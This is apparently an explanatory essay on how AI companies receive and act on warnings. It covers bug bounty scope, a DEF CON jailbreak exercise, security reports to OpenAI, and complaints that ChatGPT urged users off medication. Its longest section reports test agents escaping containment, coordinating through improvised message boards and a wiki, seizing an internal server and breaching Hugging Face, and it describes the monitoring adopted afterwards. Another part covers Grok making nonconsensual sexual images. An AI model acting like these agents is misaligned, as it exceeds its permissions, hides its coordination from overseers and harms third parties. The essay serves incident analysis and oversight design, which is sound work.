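| Jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
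| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The companies nearly always accept reports of the problems at the top of the table, which would count as vulnerabilities in any software. They are much less consistent about accepting reports of problems with what the model says to users.

Suppose a chatbot persuades a man with a psychiatric illness to stop taking his medication, and his sister reports it through a bug bounty. There was no attacker, no data leaked, and the conversation affected only the man's own account. An engineer who asks the chatbot the same questions may get a sensible answer, and no single line of code is at fault. An employee can therefore apply the rules correctly and close the report as out of scope without checking whether the chatbot gave the advice.

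Eight companies told researchers that they excluded some AI problems because they had no demonstrable security impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because nobody could reproduce the problem reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That reasoning makes sense when the user is deliberately trying to get a rude poem out of the model, but much less sense if a company applies it to the sister's report, because the harm occurred in the user's own session.

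OpenAI argued that safety problems in a model are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and usually need a lot of research. This is a fair reason not to pay a bounty for each one, because bounty programmes exist to find things that engineers can fix, and retraining a model is a different job from correcting a line of code. Piao and colleagues also point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. On this view, the public has started to expect a new kind of harm prevention from software, rather than the companies having narrowed the meaning of security.

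But then outsiders need somewhere else to send the report. Eight companies, including OpenAI, directed AI problems to a separate form or address and offered no reward. Outsiders do not know which department reads those messages or what it does with them. By the time of the survey, nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, had gone further and encouraged AI reports, with detailed rules about which ones they wanted.

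Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, although these problems made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that the survey linked to the companies. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates the share of harms that journalists can see. The survey covers written policies up to August 2025, which companies do not always follow. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed AI vulnerabilities even though its policy never mentions them.

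### How one panel judged 200 reports

In August 2024, the organisers of an exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried a broader rule, under which a report counted if it showed that the system contradicted its own documentation. The system was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests and answers. The organisers had deliberately filled the documentation with ambitious claims. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports, and a panel from OLMo's safety programme paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*).

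The panel asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. It could not study every report in full, so it began with quick checks and carefully reviewed only the reports that passed. The panel returned most reports at the first check. The most common reason was that the sender had shown one example of a failure that everybody already knew could happen.

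A single failure proves much less about a language model than about ordinary software. Suppose a company claims in its documentation that its system will refuse 99% of harmful requests (an invented figure). Someone who tries 100 such requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer even if the claim is true. If the system answers five or more of 100 randomly chosen harmful requests, the claim is probably false, because that would happen only about 0.3% of the time if it were true. The exercise's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide attempts that failed to produce a flaw.

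Most of the hackers were not used to gathering evidence in this way. One security engineer kept submitting single prompts that got past the filter and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 payment for interesting single examples and kept the $500 payment for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then produced so many single jailbreaks that the panel had stopped paying for them by the end of the day. The engineer was annoyed again, but he talked to the panel, learned to build a proper case and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

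Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation seemed to approve of using OLMo for legal advice. He showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up, and the panel changed the documentation to rule out that use. The hazard was real, since in two incidents before the exercise lawyers had filed court papers containing cases that chatbots had invented. The change helps people who read the documentation, but a company could dismiss almost any awkward flaw by ruling out the affected use, so that later reports of the flaw no longer contradict the documentation. Turner had a similar worry about powerful organisations that specify which hazards they recognise.

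While working through the reports, the panel also discovered a mistake of its own. WildGuard was supposed to guarantee a refusal when it detected a harmful request, but in this setup it only prompted OLMo to refuse, and OLMo did not always refuse. Many of the reports reflected this weakness, although it was not described in them.

A company could copy the panel's criteria more easily than its working conditions. The panel sat in the same room as the participants, and volunteers helped people improve their reports. McGregor and colleagues write that the event would have failed without this. An ordinary user who has had one alarming conversation gets no such help and usually cannot test whether the same thing happens to other people.

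### Why companies turn so many reports away

Most of the DEF CON participants' reports failed the first check, even though the participants were there to find flaws. Some contained claims that their own data did not support. An open form on the internet attracts worse reports, because a sender can use a chatbot to write a convincing report about a vulnerability that does not exist, and checking the report takes far longer than writing it.

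The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, had this problem. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's reports were real vulnerabilities, which is close to the 4% in the invented example of the complaint filter. Each false report took up the small team's time. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites a news report that the project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 to stop the flood of false reports.

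Duplicates add to the work, since many people may find the same jailbreak and each expects an answer. Narrow scope rules let a company reject whole classes of report with little effort. Bounty platforms such as Bugcrowd also filter senders by their record, which McGregor and colleagues recommend as a way to reduce the load. Both methods save time on bad reports, but they are likely to exclude good reports about unfamiliar problems or from first-time reporters.

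### Security researchers who reported holes to OpenAI

A report can also stall when it describes an ordinary security hole. In September 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of OpenAI's security that covered warnings from both employees and outsiders. Independent researchers had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal messages, see the company's code and view users' chat logs. They said that when they contacted OpenAI, "the company initially disregarded them", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the opening of the story.

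*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how one group of researchers, from the security company Hacktron, broke into OpenAI's systems on 25 July. They took control of OpenAI's user forum through a flaw in a program it used to read uploaded images. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a mistake in the login system let the researchers take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees. Some of those accounts had access to OpenAI's private code. To prove they had access, the researchers submitted a harmless change to the code for review, and then stopped.

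Their timeline does not suggest neglect. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report, and the researchers thanked it for the "fast resolution of this issue". The friction was over how they had tested, which OpenAI objected to at first, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese account of the Times story. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was regrettable that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

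OpenAI added that it had "explicitly excluded" the forum from its bounty programme, and that the payment was only for the flaw on its own side. The exclusion was reasonable because another company, Discourse, hosted the forum, and OpenAI cannot invite strangers to attack someone else's servers. But a criminal would have ignored the exclusion, and researchers who kept strictly to the rules would have missed the route to OpenAI's code, which ran through the forum.

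Patrick Wardle's experience fits the Times's description better. Wardle works at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy. In September the foundation reported through OpenAI's official bounty programme that an attacker who had already compromised someone's device could read all of that person's ChatGPT conversations and secretly control their browser. According to Wardle, the foundation heard nothing for a long time. The report reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at OpenAI. The company then fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle thought far too little.

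The need for a compromised device may have made the report look less urgent, but that would not explain why it went unanswered. Hacktron's researchers also messaged friends at OpenAI the day they filed their report, but a researcher with no friends there would have had only the form.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers submit. He thanked the researchers and conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster. In November OpenAI raised its top bounty to as much as $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also planned a security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Higher payments give people more reason to look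 for serious flaws, but they would not have helped Wardle much unless someone had also read his report sooner.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some users who could not reach OpenAI directly asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate the company. B2B News (2025), summarising an investigation by the magazine Wired, counts at least seven complaints to the FTC since November 2022 about mental health crises that the senders blamed on ChatGPT.

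Gizmodo describes several of the complaints. A person in Virginia talked to ChatGPT about what they took to be "a real, unfolding spiritual and legal crisis", and it produced vivid stories about assassins hunting them and the people closest to them betraying them. A parent in Utah wrote that their son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

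Nobody has published an independent check of these accounts, and a person in a crisis may misremember a conversation. Seven complaints also can't show how common the problem is. But they describe the same sort of harm as the nearly 50 crises the New York Times later found. OpenAI could have checked its chat logs to see what the chatbot had said, whereas the FTC had only the complaints.

The FTC collects complaints, looks for patterns and may eventually bring a case against a company, but it does not normally resolve individual complaints. A case can change how a company behaves, but this process is a slow way to alert engineers that a chatbot is currently talking someone out of taking medicine.

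### Standard forms, legal protection and public routes

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. The paper does not test whether these reforms work.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. It is an online form that accepts reports of any kind of flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the sender to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a sender can fill in up to 30.

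The sister in the earlier example could answer that harm had occurred and no attacker was involved, then continue filling in the form. The software would turn her answers into a standard report, which she could keep or send to several companies, security agencies and public databases at once. Each company would still decide what to do with it. Security researchers have tried early versions on real flaws and suggested improvements, and several organisations have agreed to receive the reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

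Legal protection for testers is already fairly common among companies that think about AI flaws. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use or even a computer crime law. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of this promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. A company can make the promise only for itself, so OpenAI could not have protected Hacktron from a complaint by Discourse.

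Public databases let people report a problem without the company's agreement. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from users, journalists and researchers, and editors review each one. By the end of 2024 it held 1,130 incidents. Researchers use it. McGregor and colleagues, for example, cite its entries on the invented court cases to explain why OLMo's documentation should rule out legal advice. But the database cannot make a company reply.

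California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for both developers and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents". Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, so there is no official account yet of how much the public has used the new channel.

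The law's scope is also narrow. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that kills or injures someone. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. It does not cover a chatbot telling one young man in Utah to stop taking his medication.

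## Smaller problems that draw attention from larger ones

Engineers can take a warning seriously and act on it, yet fail to prevent the harm because they fix something smaller than the underlying problem. At Aberfan, officials who had received complaints about the tip agreed to clear the drains. An AI company can make the same mistake with events that its own staff notice, even if nobody outside has complained.

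In a hypothetical case, a coding agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a file nobody asked it to touch. An engineer looks for the usual causes and finds that the agent had permission to change a folder it only needed to read. She corrects the permission, checks that the agent can no longer delete anything there and closes the case. She has explained how the agent could delete the file but not why it did, and nobody now has the job of finding out. Because her repair works, she will get no further evidence until the agent does something similar in another folder.

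A busy team will fix the incorrect permission before addressing the agent's behaviour, and this is usually sensible. The permission has an owner, a known fix and a quick way to check that the fix worked, while the agent's behaviour has none of these.

Engineers also have a sound reason to become less suspicious of a deeper problem after they find an ordinary fault. Suppose that in a given week a server has a 10% chance of an ordinary fault and an independent 5% chance of trouble from a deeper problem with the models that use it, and that either would cause an outage. The chance of an outage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%, so after an outage the probability of the deeper problem is 5/14.5, or about 34%. If engineers then find an ordinary fault, that probability falls back to 5%, because the fault is enough to explain the outage.

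This reasoning fails if the fault only gave the deeper problem a way to cause harm. An unlocked door doesn't explain a burglary by itself, because somebody still had to go in and steal something.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

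In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board. The agents were supposed to work alone. OpenAI has not explained what the team did with this information.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. They found that the agents were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as both a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons. The staff may have expected a hacking test to involve hacking, but that would not explain why the agents were probing OpenAI's own network.

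Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it fail. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

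Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed, although the people who responded to the June alert had identified it eight days earlier. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

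### The victim noticed first

All of these early signals came from inside OpenAI. The outsider was Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion and made it public on 16 July, blaming an "autonomous AI agent system", The Decoder reports. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another internal alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity on its own systems. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same break-in. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

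Someone who knew that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet before might have read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and checked OpenAI's logs that day. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have limited the damage to OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents were still attacking. They gained full control of one cluster of machines there three days later, on 19 July.

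An outsider had noticed other OpenAI agents even earlier. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, writes that agents began posting on a dormant German wiki on 24 May, and that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). It was reasonable for a wiki moderator to treat the posts as spam. There is no public evidence that the moderator contacted OpenAI.

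SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June and that the editing stopped the next day. That was less than a week before the alert of 27 June. OpenAI later said the wiki activity was unrelated to the breach, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The agents may have been different, but in both places agents were sharing information through a channel nobody had given them for that purpose. It is not known whether the people who visited the wiki told those who handled the June alert.

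### Decoy or ordinary repair

The people who responded in early July had good reasons for their actions. A service had failed because of what looked like an ordinary fault, and its software had a serious flaw unknown to its maker. They fixed the flaw and reported it within two days. They also restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do, and three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt version failed on 6 July. The agents later got out through a different flaw, also unknown at the time. On this view, OpenAI repaired an ordinary fault with partial information and then had bad luck.

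Security expert Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), points out that the security team knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add monitoring to catch them doing it again, which he calls "nothing short of negligence".

His criticism holds even if the responders had never heard of the message board. They knew on 5 July that models under test had seized control of one of the company's servers. They did not need a message from another team to see that this contradicted the belief that the test environment would contain the models. Their partial information is therefore less of an excuse than it first appears.

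The repair also left open why the agents were doing this. OpenAI later attributed it partly to the test itself. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. The agents rarely gave up, and as they kept trying, they turned to methods outside the rules. OpenAI also found that one training run had rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone, and that this behaviour became more common as the training continued.

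In May there were signs that some tasks were impossible and that models kept trying to complete them anyway. On 8 May an agent tried to break into Artifactory because its task depended on online files that it could not open. Four days later another agent posted a note asking for a file missing from its task. A patch to Artifactory could not fix either problem.

"Decoy" fairly describes what happened from 5 to 7 July. The flaw was real, fixing it was useful, and the people who fixed it believed that they had dealt with the danger. The word fits the earlier signals less well. In late May, the team that had the information seems not to have passed it on. On 27 June, the staff on call had no smaller repair to distract them. They looked directly at the agents' behaviour and judged that the test could continue. OpenAI has not disclosed their reasons, so it is unclear whether they misread the warning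 or overrode it.

The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the company's own investigation was outside their remit. The only account of who knew what is therefore OpenAI's, which the company published in two slightly different versions on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary for general readers says that they "should have".

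### Can a list of severe risks be a decoy?

A whole list of risks could also draw attention from risks that aren't on it. A company might write down the worst things its models could do, test for them thoroughly and come to believe that a model that passes is safe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company measures and the safeguards they require. In a revision of 15 April 2025, OpenAI kept three main categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion, which the previous version had tracked, and said it would address it through other policies.

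Ten days later, OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In early May, the company acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not included a specific test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

The criteria would have excluded sycophancy almost by design. Flattery does harm gradually and is hard to measure, and a company can withdraw a flattering model. Requiring a risk to be measurable also favours problems that already have clear boundaries, as Turner's decoys tend to.

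But a list with a gap is a decoy only if someone neglected the missing problem because they were working on the listed problems or felt reassured by the list, and there is no public evidence that this happened in April 2025. OpenAI had never meant the framework to cover every kind of harm, and its separate guidelines for model behaviour already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have helped, since a test of whether a model can change people's minds might not reveal that it praises their bad ideas. The new model's tone is a better candidate for a decoy, because some people who tried the model were more concerned about its tone than its flattery.

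The Hugging Face breach raises a different problem, because cybersecurity was on the list. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure its models' cybersecurity ability, and it had switched off some safeguards so that the score would show what the models could do. The 2025 framework required safeguards before release for a model with "high" ability in a category, and also during development only if the ability was "critical". The company might therefore not know how carefully to run a test until it had the result.

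Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The framework mentioned models that undermine safeguards, but only among topics for further research, without thresholds like those for hacking ability. It therefore gave people a stronger reason to ask how well a model could hack than to ask what it might do to OpenAI during the test.

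Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now so capable "in so many dimensions" that people can lose track of any one of them. That is a reason to keep a list of those dimensions, but it explains less in this case because hacking was the one ability the test was meant to measure.

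### A test to use before closing a case

A useful test has to identify a decoy before a disaster, when it is harder to recognize. One possibility is, before closing a case, to list the odd things people have noticed and check whether the fault the engineers found would have produced each of them. Anything the fault doesn't explain stays open, with someone assigned to it, even if the service is working again.

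For the flaw that gave the agents control of Artifactory, the answers in early July would have been:

| What someone at OpenAI knew by 6 July | Did the flaw explain it? |
|---|---|
| Artifactory had failed | Only in part, because the agents' heavy use had overloaded it |
| Agents had taken control of Artifactory | It explained how they did it, but not why |
| Agents that should have worked alone were exchanging messages | No, because they had set up the first message board with ordinary access |
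| Agents had reached the internet in late May | No, because they first used this flaw on 26 June |

The table contains only events that turned out to matter. A list drawn up by the responders at the time would also have included many harmless oddities, and a company that explained every one before restarting anything would rarely restart.

A version of the decision rule for user complaints can help here. Suppose a breach would do 200 times as much harm as pausing the tests for a few more days, and the pause would be long enough to find and remove the cause. The pause does the same harm whether or not a breach was coming, so the company should pause if the chance of a breach is above 1/200, or 0.5%. Agents already controlled one server for unknown reasons, so it would have been hard to argue that the chance was lower than that.

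Anthropic did something like this with the three faults in Claude, when it went on looking into unexplained complaints after finding two of them.

The test depends on having the odd events recorded in one place. The leaders who handled the July outage could not have listed the internet access in late May if nobody had told them about it. The company needs a shared record that different teams add to and responders read before they restart anything. Ideally, someone other than the engineer who made the repair would check the record, since that engineer has the most reason to believe the repair worked.

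People also need permission to investigate the problems that remain. Reuters, quoted by Willison, reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at the agents' behaviour after the breach but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. Reuters relied on four unnamed sources. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

### How OpenAI changed its response to incidents

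OpenAI accepts that its handling of early warning signs contributed to the breach. In the technical report, it writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several kinds of specialist. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must respond. It will also set out who may stop a test and who must approve a restart.

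OpenAI is also extending automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning, which did not cover the tests involved in the breach. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is building systems that would stop a test if nobody responds.

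This reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the staff on call could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the monitor had rated that alert as severe, they would have had to pause the test, because the alarm was not false. But thirty minutes is a short time to understand a new kind of behaviour, and if most severe alerts turn out to be harmless, tired staff may start to call them false too quickly.

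OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the breach to make the monitors better at spotting this kind.

The new rules on restarts are the most relevant to the mistake of early July. Someone with clear authority will have to approve a restart, but OpenAI has not said that this person must first check for unexplained events. Without that check, a manager on 7 July could still have seen that a patched server worked and approved the restart.

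According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by large AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. It proposes that companies track such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. METR also asks companies to let these researchers run the models themselves and examine the training data, which they would need to do to find out why a model misbehaved.

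## Complaints rejected because of who made them

A company can read a complaint, understand it and still give it little weight because of who sent it. Its recipients may think the sender doesn't understand the product, dislikes the company or wants something from it. The British Railways manager who told the haulier Wynn that "the hazard was of your firm's making" had understood at least part of the letter, but he treated the firm as the problem.

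The identity of a complaint's sender is often useful evidence. An engineer's diagnosis of a fault usually deserves more weight than a passer-by's, and a competitor has a reason to exaggerate. People make a mistake when they discount a source more than its record justifies, or when they discount it instead of making an easy check.

### Experiments on criticism from outsiders

In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) had people read criticism of a group they belonged to. Some readers learned that the speaker was a fellow member and others that the speaker was an outsider. Readers reacted more defensively to the same criticism when it came from an outsider, and they disliked the outsider more. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

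Hornsey and Imani (2004) tested whether people reject outsiders' criticism because outsiders know less. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, they gave Australians criticism of Australia from other Australians, foreigners who had lived there, and foreigners who had not. Having lived in Australia did little to improve how the foreigners' criticism was received. Readers cared more about whether the critic seemed to want to help. In *Shooting the messenger* (2013), Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor also varied the quality of the arguments and found that better arguments helped insiders but not outsiders.

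If companies react the same way, a security researcher could prove her expertise and supply good evidence, and the engineers could still dismiss her warning because they think she wants to embarrass them.

Other psychologists have found the effect too. Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre (2019) report in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* that people put off their own work to argue with an outsider's criticism. Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006) found that people preferred internal critics even when the group being criticised was not their own, so part of the reaction may come from a social convention about who is allowed to criticise whom, not just from hurt pride.

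### How far people discount advice

Advice need not be critical for people to discount it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice taking in decision making*, asked people general knowledge questions, such as the year in which a historical event took place. Participants wrote down an estimate, saw another person's estimate and gave a final answer. The weight that they put on the advice is

*w* = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

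Someone who first says 1900, sees an adviser's guess of 1850 and settles on 1885 has moved 15 years out of a possible 50, so *w* is 30%. Participants typically gave advice roughly this much weight. Two people who know about equally much and make independent mistakes would do better to average their guesses.

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's reasons. They also found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one, so an outsider whose first report is a false alarm may struggle to regain trust.

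*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey et al., 2022) combined more than 100 datasets and found that people moved, on average, 39% of the way from their initial estimate toward the advice they received, so they gave their own estimate more weight than the advice.

Moderately discounting advice adds little error. When your own estimate and the advice are equally good and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of *w* leaves, on average, a fraction (1 − *w*)² + *w*² of the original squared error. Equal weights leave 50% of it, a weight of 30% leaves 58%, and ignoring the advice leaves all of it. But the same average weight can leave more error if the weight varies. Soll and Larrick (2009) showed in *Strategies for revising judgment* that people often ignore the advice completely and at other times split the difference. Someone who ignores it 40%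 of the time and splits the difference the other 60% also has an average weight of 30%, but is left with 70% of the squared error.

Many safety decisions are all-or-nothing, so a manager who moves 30% of the way towards a critic's view may still release the product on schedule.

These experiments can't show how often companies dismiss good warnings. The participants were mostly individuals with little at stake, and the criticism often concerned a nation's character, which can't be checked against a log. A company has procedures, lawyers and many readers, any of which could reduce the bias or make it worse. Evidence from workplaces is mixed. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison, Rothman and Soll (2011), found that people with more power took less advice. But *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, by Menon and Pfeffer (2003), described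 managers at two firms who valued outside ideas more than those of their own colleagues, whom they saw as rivals. Companies also pay consultants because they value outside ideas. Outsiders seem to have more trouble when they offer unsolicited criticism.

### Early warnings about Grok's image tool

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can also use it inside the social network X. On 4 August 2025 xAI, which then owned X, released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity.

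Ten days later, 15 campaign groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), describes a test on 11 August in which Spicy mode was not available for photos that users uploaded, but would undress people in pictures that Grok had made, who could resemble real people. The groups warned that xAI could remove the restriction on uploaded photos at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

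In December xAI built its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask it to change the person's clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* (2026) points out that the August version had made it harder to use real photos.

The groups had therefore identified the right safeguard and what would happen without it. They did not predict when xAI would remove it, or that Grok would do this inside a social network. When they wrote about children, they mostly discussed minors using the tool, and they did not specifically warn that it would make sexual images of children.

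They also did not address the letter to xAI. The company may have heard about it, but there is no public evidence that anyone there read it and rejected it. The people who demonstrably had the letter were regulators, and in January the federation was still asking them to open investigations. Other warnings did reach X or xAI:

| When | Who gave the warning | Who received it | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
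| June 2025 | A user, in a post with over 27 million views | The public, on X | Grok was editing photos of real women to undress them |
| August 2025 | 15 campaign groups | Regulators and prosecutors | Spicy mode, and the risk of allowing real photos |
| Before the scandal | X's safety teams, reportedly | X's management | Possibly illegal sexual images of children or celebrities |
| Before the scandal | Staff, reportedly | Musk | Inappropriate content made by Grok |
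| 1 January 2026 | A user on X | A member of xAI's staff, who replied | Putting people in bikinis without protecting children |

The account of X's safety teams comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. Two people told the reporters that the teams had repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages. The teams also had trouble finding out which part of xAI to contact. X's filters normally caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, so they could miss new images made by Grok.

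One person who worked with the image generator said that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and guessed that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If that is even roughly right, xAI could have known what the tool could do without a campaign group's warning.

Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* cites a source at X who said that staff had consistently raised concerns, including with Musk. Another source said that Musk had long been "unhappy about over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on the image tool at a meeting shortly before the scandal. These sources are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances, but the two news organisations describe similar concerns, and neither company gave them a detailed reply. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)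 describes a lawsuit in which a former engineer also alleges that he had repeatedly complained about safety.

### How many images Grok made

The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. At that rate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

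CCDH estimated that 23,000 of these images appeared to show children. This estimate must rest on about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be from about 18,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone, and the software may also have misjudged some people's ages. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photos, or establish who had consented. Some adult performers had asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves, so not every image was abusive.

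A sceptic might doubt CCDH's count because the group campaigns against online abuse and has fought X in court. The New York Times (2026) did its own, more conservative analysis, which covered nine days and counted only images of women. It found at least 1.8 million sexualised images, or 41% of the posts. The two estimates differ by more than a million, but either would have justified an immediate response.

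### What xAI replied

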